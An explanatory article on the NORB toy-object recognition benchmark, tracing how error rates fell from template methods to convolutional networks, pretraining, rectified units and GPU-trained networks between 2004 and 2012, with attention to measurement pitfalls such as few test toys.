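# Object recognition accuracy from NORB to modern image classifiers

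## NORB and how recognition accuracy is measured

Object recognition is the task of naming the things in a picture. In its simplest form, image classification, a program receives one image and picks one category from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "four-legged animal". Researchers compare programs by running them on the same collection of labelled pictures, called a benchmark, and counting the mistakes.

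NORB, the NYU Object Recognition Benchmark, is a collection of photographs of 50 toys, each seen from 324 directions and under six kinds of light. Yann LeCun and Fu Jie Huang of New York University and Léon Bottou of NEC Labs published it in 2004. It was designed to test whether a program can identify the kind of object from shape alone. Larger benchmarks of everyday photographs later replaced it. The best known is ImageNet, whose yearly competition began in 2010 and covered 1,000 categories.

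### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. Its input is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A NORB example is a pair of 96-by-96-pixel images, or 18,432 numbers. Writing rules by hand to turn that many numbers into the word "truck" is impractical, so researchers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each, and fit the classifier to them.

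A neural network is a classifier with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score per category, and the highest score is the network's answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training means feeding in a labelled image, computing how far the scores are from the right answer, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) trained a convolutional network with 90,575 weights and updated them about 250,000 times. The layers of a convolutional network slide small learned filters over the image, so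 a filter that detects an edge or corner can detect it anywhere in the image.

Accuracy on the training images proves little, because a large network can reproduce the right answers without having learned anything that carries over to new pictures. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained networks on NORB that made no mistakes on their training images after three to six passes through them, but such networks still misclassified some new images. Benchmarks therefore have a training set, which researchers may use however they like, and a test set of images that played no part in training, on which they run the finished classifier. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which the whole discipline depends.

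The error rate is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong, and accuracy is 100% minus the error rate. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark, because random guessing gets 80% of images wrong with five equally common categories and 99.9% wrong with 1,000.

Photographs of everyday scenes add a complication, because they often contain several things while the answer key names only one. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A classifier has no means of working out which of the two the label names. The organisers of the ImageNet competition therefore let each classifier return five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. Top-5 error is the share of images on which all five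 answers miss:

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j \le 5} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the $j$-th answer for image $i$ matches the label and 1 otherwise, so one match among the five answers brings the minimum to 0. Top-1 error counts only the first answer. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the competition used top-5 alone. The error rates themselves differ a great deal, however, and top-5 error can never exceed top-1 error. On a benchmark with five categories, top-5 error would be zero for every classifier. NORB error rates are all top-1, so they are not comparable with ImageNet's top-5 figures.

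### Fifty green toys

LeCun and colleagues designed NORB to test recognition by shape alone. They chose ten toys from each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. They painted all 50 the same bright green and converted the photographs to grey to remove colour and surface texture as clues. Colour and texture help in finding a particular object, but LeCun and colleagues regard them as distractions in naming a general category. Trucks come in many colours, so if a classifier learned from a few red training trucks that red means truck, its accuracy on new trucks would depend on whether they happened to be red.

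Each toy stood on a grey turntable 70 cm across. Two cameras on a swivelling arm photographed it from 41 cm away. They were 7.5 cm apart, roughly the distance between human eyes. A computer turned the table in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 azimuths, and raised the arm in steps of 5 degrees from 30 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, giving 9 elevations. It also switched four studio lights through six on-off combinations, for a total of 9 × 36 × 6 = 1,944 settings per toy. Each camera took one picture at each setting, so the 50 toys produced 97,200 stereo pairs, or 194,400 images.

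The makers then looked for accidental clues. Each toy had started in a different position, so "zero degrees" might mean facing left for one animal and 30 degrees to the right for another. Most of the airplanes were bigger than the human figures, so the makers rescaled each toy to make its largest dimension across all its images 80 pixels. The project page, NYU's *NORB*, illustrates how the green paint let them cut each toy out of its photograph by colour and paste it, with its own shadow, onto a new background.

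Five toys of each category supply the training images and the other five supply the test images. If the photographs had been split at random, similar views of the same toy would have appeared in both sets. A classifier could then label a test image by matching it to a nearby view of the same toy, and its score would measure how well it remembered those 50 toys. With the toys kept separate, a classifier trained on five trucks has to recognise five others it has never seen. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes a similar split for MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits, in which no writer contributed to both the training and test sets.

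The two halves are not completely separate, because both use the same six lightings. In the plainest version of NORB, every toy is also centred on an even background. LeCun and colleagues warned that these conditions are unrealistically favourable to template methods, which classify an image by comparing the whole of it with stored examples.

### Two datasets under one name

From the cut-out toys the makers composed four datasets of rising difficulty. Later papers mostly use the easiest and the hardest.

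The easiest version is small NORB, which the 2004 paper calls the normalized-uniform set. It has centred toys, uniform backgrounds and five categories. It uses only every second azimuth, 18 instead of 36, so each toy contributes 9 elevations × 18 azimuths × 6 lighting conditions = 972 pairs. With 25 toys on each side of the split, there are 24,300 training pairs and 24,300 test pairs. *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005) fixes the split, with toys 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 of each category for training and toys 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 for testing.

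Jittered-cluttered NORB alters the same 972 views, as Huang and LeCun (2004) describe in *THE NORB DATASET, V1.0*. Each toy is shifted slightly off-centre, tilted by up to 5 degrees, and changed at random in size, brightness and contrast. The background is a busy natural scene, and a second toy, the distractor, stands towards the edge of the picture and sometimes covers part of the main one. According to the paper, the distractor comes from the training toys, so a classifier that has memorised those toys may recognise the distractor and give the wrong answer. A sixth category, "no object", is for pictures that contain only background and distractor.

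Each file of this version holds 29,160 pairs (6 categories × 5 toys × 972 views), counting the "no object" pictures as if they also came from five toys. The training set has ten such files, each with new random changes, for a total of 291,600 pairs, and the test set has two, for a total of 58,320. The 2004 paper describes shifts of up to 3 pixels in 96 by 96 images, but the downloadable files have shifts of up to 6 pixels in 108 by 108 images.

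Papers use "NORB" for both small NORB and the jittered-cluttered version, and the page that distributes the jittered-cluttered files is titled *THE NORB DATASET*. In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues announced a record error rate of 2.53% on small NORB, which they called "NORB". In February 2012, three of the same researchers, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, announced a record of 2.70% on the jittered-cluttered version in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, and the paper's closing table also labels the dataset "NORB". Because the two records are for different versions, the higher second figure doesn't show that the group's results got worse.

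Error rates from the two versions do not belong in one series. The hard version, jittered-cluttered NORB, has twelve times as many training pairs and one more category. It also tests a different skill, because the classifier has to separate the toy from its surroundings before it can name it. A smaller problem is that some experiments use both pictures of each pair and others use only one. The 2004 convolutional network made more than twice as many errors on the hard version when it was given only one picture.

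### Twenty-five test toys

The 24,300 pairs in the test set show only 25 toys, 972 times each. Mistaking one boxy toy car for a truck from every angle and in every light therefore adds 4 percentage points to a classifier's error rate, and making the mistake from half the angles adds 2. Two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 3% may differ only in how they handle one car. On jittered-cluttered NORB, each toy appears in 1,944 of the 58,320 test pairs, so a single toy can add up to 3.3 percentage points.

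Recognition errors can cluster in particular categories. On the version of NORB with textured backgrounds, LeCun and colleagues noticed that their network tended to mistake cars and space shuttles for trucks.

The standard error of a score is roughly the amount by which it would typically change on a fresh test set of the same kind. For $n$ independent test items and an error rate $e$, it is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. An error rate of 5% on 24,300 independent pairs would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, but 972 views of one car are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions are often about one passage of text. If the results within a group agree perfectly, each group counts as a single observation. Small NORB would then have 25 observations and a standard error of 4.4 points, about 31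 times as large.

The truth lies somewhere between, because a classifier usually gets some views of a toy right and others wrong. The usual correction for the middle ground multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$, which normally lies between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a group are. With $m = 972$, even a weak likeness is expensive. Taking $\rho = 0.1$ purely for illustration, the variance grows 98-fold, the 24,300 pairs carry the weight of about 250 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Real tests with much smaller groups already show a marked effect. In a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

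*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much test scores vary when school mathematics problems share templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. Resampling whole templates from the test can estimate this variation, but 10 templates were too few for it to work well. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. NORB has much the same problem, with five test toys per category.

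This matters most for claims about toys in general. When two classifiers are tested on the same 25 toys, some of the luck is common to both and cancels out, which is why Miller recommends comparing systems item by item. A one-point improvement on NORB can therefore be real for these toys, but a fixed split cannot show whether it would hold for 25 others.

The training half has the same weakness. Cireşan and colleagues called NORB "unusual" because it has so few toys per category that networks learn quickly but generalize poorly. Their networks' error ranged from 1.72% to 3.69% when only the random starting weights differed. A record therefore depends partly on whether researchers report the average of their runs, as this group did, or the best one.

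### The benchmarks around NORB

Besides MNIST, three other collections recur in the history of the field. Caltech-101 dates from September 2003, the month the NORB project began. It contains pictures of objects in 101 categories, most with about 50 images (Caltech, 2022), and has 9,146 images in total, including a background category (git-disl, *The CALTECH101 dataset*). CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny colour photographs in categories that must not overlap, so pickup trucks, for example, count as neither automobiles nor trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The ImageNet challenge set covers 1,000 categories selected from the much larger ImageNet collection, and the figures below are for 2012 to 2014.

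| Benchmark | Categories | Training set | Test set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | Handwritten digits, grey, 28×28 pixels |
| Caltech-101 | 101 and a background category | 9,146 images in all, commonly 15 to 30 per category for training | Drawn from the rest | Pictures of objects, roughly 300×200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Colour photographs, 32×32 |
| Small NORB | 5 | 24,300 pairs | 24,300 pairs | Toys on a uniform background, grey stereo pairs, 96×96 |
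| Jittered-cluttered NORB | 6 | 291,600 pairs | 58,320 pairs | Toys on busy backgrounds, grey stereo pairs, 108×108 |
| ImageNet challenge | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation | Photographs from Flickr and other search engines, varying sizes |

NORB is large by number of images but small by number of distinct objects. Its makers described it in 2004 as the largest public dataset for generic object recognition, and the hard version has nearly five times as many training examples as MNIST. But NORB contains only 50 objects, whereas most photographs in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet show an object that appears nowhere else in the set.

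The benchmarks also differ in who grades the results. After the first year, the ImageNet organisers withheld the test labels. Competitors tuned their classifiers on a separate validation set and submitted their test predictions to a server for grading. NORB has no validation set, and its test labels are included in the download. Only self-discipline stops a researcher from trying fifty variants on the test toys and publishing the best result, and readers cannot detect this from the published figure.

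### Percentage points, relative reductions and halving times

Common ways to express a gain include percentage points and relative error reduction, which can give very different impressions of the same result. A fall in error from 10% to 5% is a fall of 5 percentage points, so the classifier gets five more images right in every hundred. The relative error reduction is 50%, because the classifier makes half as many mistakes. A later fall from 2% to 1% is also a 50% relative reduction, but only one percentage point.

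Halving time brings in the calendar. It is the number of years that a record error rate takes to fall by half. A record that drops from 16% to 4% in six years has halved twice, so its halving time is three years. When the fall is not a whole number of halvings, the formula is

$$T = t \cdot \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(e_0/e_1)}$$

for a fall from $e_0$ to $e_1$ over $t$ years. A record that goes from 10% to 6% in three years has a halving time of 4.1 years.

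Relative reduction and halving time suit long series of results, because gains in percentage points must shrink as the error approaches zero. They also magnify noise when the error is low, whether it comes from wrong labels, as on ImageNet, or from having few test toys, as on NORB. The 2012 record on jittered-cluttered NORB cut the error rate from 5.00% to 2.70%. Cireşan and colleagues list this as a 46% improvement, but it is a drop of 2.3 percentage points, less than the 3.3 points that a single test toy accounts for.

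Errors on a single toy can also change the halving time substantially. If the record error rate on small NORB fell from 8% to 4% in three years, the halving time would be three years. If the second classifier had misclassified one more toy from half its angles, the new record would have been 6% and the halving time 7.2 years.

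## Learned features overtake template matching on NORB, 2004 to 2010

LeCun and colleagues published NORB in 2004 with its first error rates, to compare template methods with a convolutional network. On small NORB, the network made about half as many mistakes as the best template method. On jittered-cluttered NORB, the researchers could not train the template methods at all. By 2010, the record error rates on both versions had fallen by more than half, mostly through longer training and small changes to the networks.

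### Template methods and a network on the same toys

The simplest classifier in the 2004 paper was linear. For each category, it multiplied every pixel by a separate weight and added up the products, then picked the category with the highest total. This worked poorly for toys on a rotating turntable because each pixel counted for or against "truck" regardless of the other pixels. Its error rate was 30.2%.

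Nearest neighbour involves no training. The program stores all 24,300 training pairs, measures how much a new pair differs in brightness from each stored one, and copies the label of the closest. Its error rate was 18.4%, and voting among several close matches raised it. LeCun and colleagues said the biggest surprise of the experiment was that nearest neighbour worked at all.

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also compares images with stored ones, but training determines which stored images count and by how much. To separate two categories, it computes

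$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and decides by the sign of the result. Here $x$ is the new image, the $x_i$ are training images, $\sigma$ sets how quickly a stored image loses influence with distance, and the $\alpha_i$ are the weights that training has to find. Most of them end up at zero. The images with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and they act as the templates. NORB has five categories, so the team trained ten machines, one for each pair of categories, and let them vote.

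Training on the full image pairs had not finished after several days of computing, so the team shrank the input. One variant used a single camera's picture at low resolution. Another used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the variation among the training images, to describe each pair by 95 numbers.

| Classifier | Input | Error on small NORB |
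|---|---|---|
| Linear | Full pair | 30.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | Full pair | 18.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 95 numbers | 16.6% |
| Support vector machine | Full pair | Training did not finish |
| Support vector machine | One picture, 48×48 | 13.9% |
| Support vector machine | 95 numbers | 13.3% |
| Support vector machine | One picture, 32×32 | 12.6% |
| Convolutional network, 100 final features | Full pair | 6.8% |
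| Convolutional network, 80 final features | Full pair | 6.6% |

The drop in error from 12.6% to 6.6% is a 48% relative reduction, but errors on one and a half of the 25 test toys could account for the gap of 6 percentage points. The comparison also somewhat favours the network, which had both cameras at full resolution. The much larger gap on jittered-cluttered NORB, which nobody could measure until 2006, is better evidence.

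### Why the support vector machine stalled

The immediate problem was the amount of computation that training required. Finding the weights $\alpha_i$ is an optimisation problem whose size grows with the square of the number of training images. Jittered-cluttered NORB has a training set twelve times as large, so the problem is 144 times as large. The optimisation is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a false solution, which advocates of support vector machines often named as their great advantage. LeCun and colleagues found that convexity helped little with a task this large and difficult, because harder tasks also need more support vectors.

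To save computation, the machines were trained on centred toys and tested on shifted ones. Their error rate rose to 34% with 48×48 pictures and 48% with the 95 numbers. The convolutional network could be trained on the shifted toys directly, and its error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.1%.

A more basic objection is that comparing whole images is the wrong operation for this task. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, call Gaussian support vector machines and their relatives "little more than souped-up template matchers". In the formula above, a stored image far from $x$ contributes almost nothing, so the answer depends on the stored images nearby. The machine therefore needs stored examples close to every appearance that an object can take. If appearance varies in $d$ independent ways, each over a range $R$, and one stored image covers a stretch $r$ of each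 range, the number of images needed can grow as

$$\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^d$$

If each stored image covers a tenth of the range of each kind of variation, template matching needs up to 100 images to cover two kinds and up to a million to cover six. In jittered-cluttered NORB, the toy varies in azimuth, elevation, lighting, position, size, tilt, brightness and contrast, and the background can vary in far more ways.

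Small changes also disrupt template matching. Moving a picture with sharp edges by one pixel abruptly changes the values along every edge, so the total brightness difference between the shifted copy and the original can be large. When the background is busy, most of the pixels belong to it, so a whole-image comparison mostly compares backgrounds.

Bengio and LeCun acknowledge a limit to their argument. Engineers at the time usually gave a support vector machine hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. These features, such as descriptions of the edges in each part of the picture, remove much of the unwanted variation. Bengio and LeCun left such systems out because they wanted to measure how well a method learns without that human labour. Their NORB results show that learned features beat pixel templates, but not whether they beat hand-designed features, which was the comparison that mattered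 to most people building recognition systems in 2007.

### The 2004 network, layer by layer

The convolutional network takes in both 96×96 pictures and reduces them step by step to five scores. It alternates two operations, convolution and subsampling.

In a convolution, the program places a small filter, here a 5×5 grid of weights, over one corner of the picture. It multiplies the 25 pixel values by the 25 weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it between −1 and 1. That gives one number. The filter then moves along by one pixel and the calculation repeats, until it has covered the whole picture:

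$$c_{xy} = \tanh\left(b + \sum_{p}\sum_{q} w_{pq}\, v_{x+p,\,y+q}\right)$$

Here $v$ holds the pixel values, $w$ the filter's weights and $b$ the bias. A 5×5 filter fits in 92 positions across a picture 96 pixels wide, so it produces a 92×92 grid of numbers called a feature map. The values are high wherever the picture resembles the filter. Because the weights are the same at every position, moving the toy in the picture moves its pattern in the feature map by the same amount without otherwise changing it.

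The first layer produces eight feature maps. Two use the left camera's image, two use the right's, and four use both. This requires twelve filters, and with one bias per map, the layer has 308 weights. If every number in those maps had its own weight for every input pixel, the layer would need more than a billion weights.

Subsampling shrinks each map. The program divides the map into 4×4 blocks, averages the 16 numbers in each block, multiplies the average by a weight, adds a bias and squeezes the result as before. A map 92 numbers across becomes 23 across. This deliberately discards the exact position of a feature within its block, so that a wheel one pixel further left produces almost the same output.

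The network repeats both operations. Each of the 24 maps in the second convolution combines a different set of four of the eight earlier maps. Another subsampling reduces the maps to 6×6. The last convolution uses 6×6 filters, which fit in only one position, so each of its maps is a single number. The output layer turns these numbers into one score per category.

| Layer | Output | Width of picture behind each number | Weights |
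|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 5×5 filters | 8 maps, 92×92 | 5 pixels | 308 |
| Subsampling, 4×4 blocks | 8 maps, 23×23 | 8 pixels | 16 |
| Convolution, 6×6 filters | 24 maps, 18×18 | 28 pixels | 3,480 |
| Subsampling, 3×3 blocks | 24 maps, 6×6 | 36 pixels | 48 |
| Convolution, 6×6 filters | 100 features, 1×1 | 96 pixels | 86,500 |
| Output | 5 scores | 96 pixels | 505 |

The weight counts in the last column add up to 90,857, close to the 90,575 given in the 2004 paper. Both totals are for the network with 100 final features. The network with 80 final features had a lower error rate, 6.6%, and has about 73,500 weights.

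Training sets the filters along with all the other weights, so nobody designs them. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to a mistake, going layer by layer from the output back to the input. Early filters tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of those features that cover more and more of the picture.

The network also needs less computation than the support vector machine that worked on 32×32 pictures. It classifies an image pair in about 3.9 million multiply-and-add steps. The support vector machine needed roughly 30 million arithmetic operations for an image from only one camera that had a ninth the area of each image in the pair.

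### Clutter, and the second camera

On jittered-cluttered NORB, the network's error rate was 16.7% when LeCun and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures and 39.9% when they trained it on single pictures, with the same total amount of image data. They suggest that the network used the offset between the two pictures, which is larger for near objects than for far ones, to find the outline of the toy against its background. The four maps that combine both cameras did seem to respond to this offset, but the evidence is a visual inspection of the maps.

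Most of the mistakes came from the network classifying 7% to 14% of the images in each toy category as "no object" and 20% of the car images as trucks. It labeled only 69% of car images correctly. The test set had five cars, so the network could have produced the 20% by always mistaking one of them for a truck, or it could have been weak on cars in general. LeCun and colleagues did not break the figure down by toy.

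They also built a demonstration that ran the one-camera network on live video and picked out animals, people and vehicles at several frames per second. The network had a 39.9% error rate on the benchmark, but they wrote that it could spot most objects in ordinary scenes. They gave no error rate for the live video.

### Longer training and a hybrid, 2006

In 2006, Huang and LeCun tested nearly the same network on both versions of NORB again. Bengio and LeCun report that its error rate on jittered-cluttered NORB was 7.2%, down from 16.7%.

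Most of that fall seems to have come from longer training. Training in 2004 used roughly 250,000 weight updates, one per image pair, which was less than one pass through the training set. In 2006 the error rate was 16.4% after one pass, almost exactly the 2004 result, 7.5% after five and 7.2% after fourteen. The images were also slightly larger in 2006, so longer training may not explain the whole fall.

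By then the support vector machine could train on the hard version as well, with a cluster of 64 processors, but its error rate was 43.3%. The computing demands of training had hidden this weakness in 2004. Even with unlimited computing time, comparing whole cluttered images would have been much less accurate than using the network. The support vector machine took the equivalent of 7.6 days to train on a single 1 GHz processor, compared with 4.1 days for the network's fourteen passes, and about 50 times as long to classify an image.

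Huang and LeCun then combined the two methods by training the network, removing its last layer, and training a support vector machine on the 100 features from the layer below. The hybrid had an error rate of 5.9% on jittered-cluttered NORB, lower than either method alone.

| Method | Small NORB | Jittered-cluttered NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% |
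| Hybrid | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The hybrid still compares a new example with stored ones, but it compares features from which the network has already removed most of the background, lighting and position. The error rate of the same kind of machine fell from 43.3% to 5.9% when its input changed from pixels to learned features, which is good evidence that the pixel input was its main weakness.

The hybrid reached 5.9% error on both versions. Nair and Hinton cite that number as the best published result on small NORB in *3D Object Recognition with Deep Belief Nets*, and for the jittered-cluttered version in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010). Both citations are correct, and both refer to Bengio and LeCun's chapter. Cireşan and colleagues mistakenly credit the 5.90% to the 2004 paper, which contains no hybrid and whose best figure is 6.6%. The hybrid improved on the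 network by 0.1 percentage points on small NORB, or about 24 image pairs, and by 1.3 points on jittered-cluttered NORB, or about 760.

### The belief that deep networks needed pretraining

In the mid-2000s few researchers trained networks of more than two or three layers. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* that until recently people had thought this impractical, except for convolutional networks. Training tended to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small adjustment can improve even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

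Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) describe the difficulty in more detail in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* The lower layers have to learn features that suit the upper layers while the upper layers are themselves still changing. A large network can also fit its training images using the top two layers alone. Its training error is then low even though the lower layers have learned little, and the problem appears only when the network is tested on new images.

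The remedy, unsupervised pretraining, dates from 2006. Before training with labels, each layer in turn learns to represent its input well without them. Pretraining in these experiments usually used the task's own training images, whereas in later practice it usually means training on a separate, much larger collection. Erhan and colleagues wrote that the best results at the time involved an unsupervised step of this kind, and argued that it works by starting the training with labels in a region of weights that generalises better.

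LeCun was less convinced. In the slides of a talk, LeCun (2006) said that backpropagation trains deep networks reasonably well, and better if they have some structure, as convolutional networks do. He and Bengio later admitted that they had no definitive explanation for why convolutional networks were easier to train than other deep networks. They suspected that sharing weights across the picture constrains the network enough to help. But even convolutional networks gained a little from pretraining. On MNIST, pretraining the first layer lowered one network's error rate from 0.70% to 0.60%, which is 10 fewer wrong digits in the test set.

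### Deep belief nets on small NORB

Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto brought this kind of pretraining to NORB in 2009. Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of pixels and one layer of feature detectors, each either on or off. In the simplest case the pixels are on or off too. Given a training image, each detector switches on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of the pixels. The program then uses the same weights in the other direction to reconstruct an image from the detectors, and sets the detectors again from the reconstruction. It changes the weight between pixel $i$ and detector $j$ by

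$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size and the brackets stand for how often the pixel and the detector are on together, first for real images and then for reconstructions. Once the reconstructions behave like the real images, the two terms cancel and the weights stop changing. The labels play no part in this. The detectors' outputs can then serve as the input for another machine of the same kind, and a stack of them is a deep belief net.

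Nair and Hinton's net had 4,000 detectors in its first layer and another 4,000 above them, with a separate set of weights for each of the five categories at the top. It had 116 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the 2004 network, and took almost two weeks to train on one processor. Adding the pretrained first layer cut the error rate from 20.8% to 7.6%. Training the top layer both to model the images and to predict their labels lowered it further, to 6.5%.

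They then shifted every training pair by 2, 4 and 6 pixels in eight directions, which made the training set 25 times as large, and left the new copies unlabeled. Pretraining the first layer on these images lowered the error rate to 5.3%, and using them in the top layer as well lowered it to 5.2%, a new record. When the copies were labeled, the error rate was 5.0%.

These unlabelled images contain no new toys, so the gain came from training the net to recognize the same toys when they are shifted within the image. Much of this tolerance to shifts is built into the design of a convolutional network. Nair and Hinton's result is impressive for a net that started with almost no information about how pixels are arranged, but it beat the hybrid by only 0.7 percentage points, and the results on a single test toy could change the error rate by far more than that.

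### Plain backpropagation takes the record

Also in 2009, Rafael Uetz and Sven Behnke of the University of Bonn reported an error rate of 2.87% on small NORB, a 45% relative reduction from 5.2%, in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*. They started from random weights and trained with ordinary backpropagation, without pretraining.

Like a convolutional network, Uetz and Behnke's network connects each unit to a small patch, but it does not share weights. Every position in the picture has its own filter, so the network has a very large number of weights. A graphics card made the calculations fast enough for 1,000 passes through the training set. Every layer also received a reduced copy of the original picture and four maps of its edges. LeCun and colleagues had found in 2004 that edge filtering made every method worse, but they had replaced the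 pictures with the filtered versions, while Uetz and Behnke supplied both.

They shifted each training image at random by up to 5% of its width, much as Nair and Hinton had done, but kept the labels. In a shorter paper, *Locally-connected Hierarchical Neural Networks for GPU-accelerated Object Recognition* (2009), they add that the network overfit without the shifts. They did not test the shifts, the edge maps and the unshared weights separately on NORB, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 2.87% figure. They set the record without unsupervised pretraining but planned to try it in future work.

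The next year, Scherer, Müller and Behnke (2010) of the Bonn group examined subsampling in *Evaluation of Pooling Operations in Convolutional Architectures for Object Recognition*. They replaced averaging with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each block and so preserves a strong response that averaging would dilute among its weak neighbours. They trained a network modelled on the 2006 one five times with each method, from different starting weights. Error rates on small NORB were 7.32% with averaging and 5.22% with max-pooling, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.52 points. Letting the blocks overlap did not help.

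The spread reported with the averaged results makes the earlier records less certain. If the same design varies by more than a point between runs, the 0.1-point difference between the 2006 network and its hybrid on small NORB is too small to be meaningful, and a single run at 6.6% or 6.0% is a rough measurement.

Scherer and colleagues also reached a 5.6% error rate on jittered-cluttered NORB, then the best published result on that version. The error rate had fallen from 16.7% to 5.9% in the two years to 2006, but it fell by only another 0.3 points in the next four. On small NORB, their error rate was 4.57% after extra training passes that concentrated on difficult images. Their abstract also called this the best result to date, although Uetz and Behnke had reached 2.87% a year earlier and Behnke was an author of both papers.

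### The rectified linear unit

Each unit in a neural network applies a function to the weighted sum $x$ of its inputs. Until about 2010 the usual choices were functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh or the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The rectified linear unit uses

$$\max(0, x)$$

so it outputs zero for any negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged.

Nair and Hinton arrived at it through the restricted Boltzmann machine. A detector that is either on or off can report that a feature is present but not how strongly. They replaced each detector with an endless row of copies that share the same weights but switch on at thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If the sum $x$ is 4, about four copies are on, so the number of active copies measures the strength of the feature. Adding up the copies' probabilities gives a smooth curve,

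$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\sigma(x - i + 0.5) \approx \log(1 + e^x)$$

and $\max(0, x)$ is a simple approximation to that curve. One consequence matters for recognising objects in varying light. If a unit has no bias and every pixel becomes twice as bright, then every rectified output doubles and the pattern across the units stays the same. On-off detectors lack this property.

Rectified units also suit backpropagation, which multiplies the correction at each unit by the slope of that unit's function. The slope of the logistic function is at most a quarter and is close to zero for large sums, so the correction shrinks as it passes back through many layers. The slope of $\max(0, x)$ is exactly 1 for every positive sum, so multiplying by it does not shrink the correction.

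Nair and Hinton tested the units on jittered-cluttered NORB, shrinking the images from 108×108 to 32×32 pixels to save time. Their networks had 4,000 units in the first layer and 2,000 in the second, if there was one. The benchmark has no validation set, so to choose the network size and when to stop training, they set aside all the images of one randomly chosen training toy per category. This let them test each choice on unfamiliar toys without using the 25 test toys.

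| Layers | Pretraining | Rectified units | Binary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| One | Yes | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Two | None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Two | First layer only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Two | Both layers | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Rectified units had the lower error rate in every row. In the one-layer networks, pretraining reduced error by 4.3 percentage points with binary units but only 1.3 with rectified ones. Rectified networks without pretraining even did slightly better than pretrained binary networks, at 17.8% against 18.7% for one layer. That 0.9-point gap is small for a test set in which one toy can add up to 3.3 points, and Nair and Hinton do not report repeated runs. The 5-point advantage of rectified over binary units when neither was pretrained is harder to attribute to chance.

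None of these networks came near the 7.2% of the 2006 convolutional network or the hybrid's 5.9%. Nair and Hinton attribute this to their much smaller pictures and to their networks' lack of built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged. Their experiment was meant to compare two kinds of unit under equal conditions, not to set a record. They acknowledge that other researchers had already tried the same function in convolutional networks in 2009 and found that it improved recognition.

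Pretraining still lowered the error rate of the two-layer rectified network from 17.6% to 15.2%, and Nair and Hinton used it in their best system. But the results showed that changing one simple function could produce much of the improvement that researchers had credited to pretraining. Opinion changed slowly. In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues still called it "contrary to common belief" that backpropagation could train deep networks successfully. By November of that year, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) wrote in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* that recent results suggested pretraining added little once a network had the right nonlinear function. They never published the paper in a journal or at a conference, and posted it online only in 2016.

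## Large networks trained on graphics processors, 2011 and 2012

By 2010 researchers had tried most parts of a modern image classifier on NORB, but computing time limited how large a network they could train and how many designs they could compare. In the next two years, two groups got past that limit by using graphics processors, chips made for video games that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA set new records on both versions of NORB. At the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network in the 2012 ImageNet competition and beat the second-place team by about ten percentage points.

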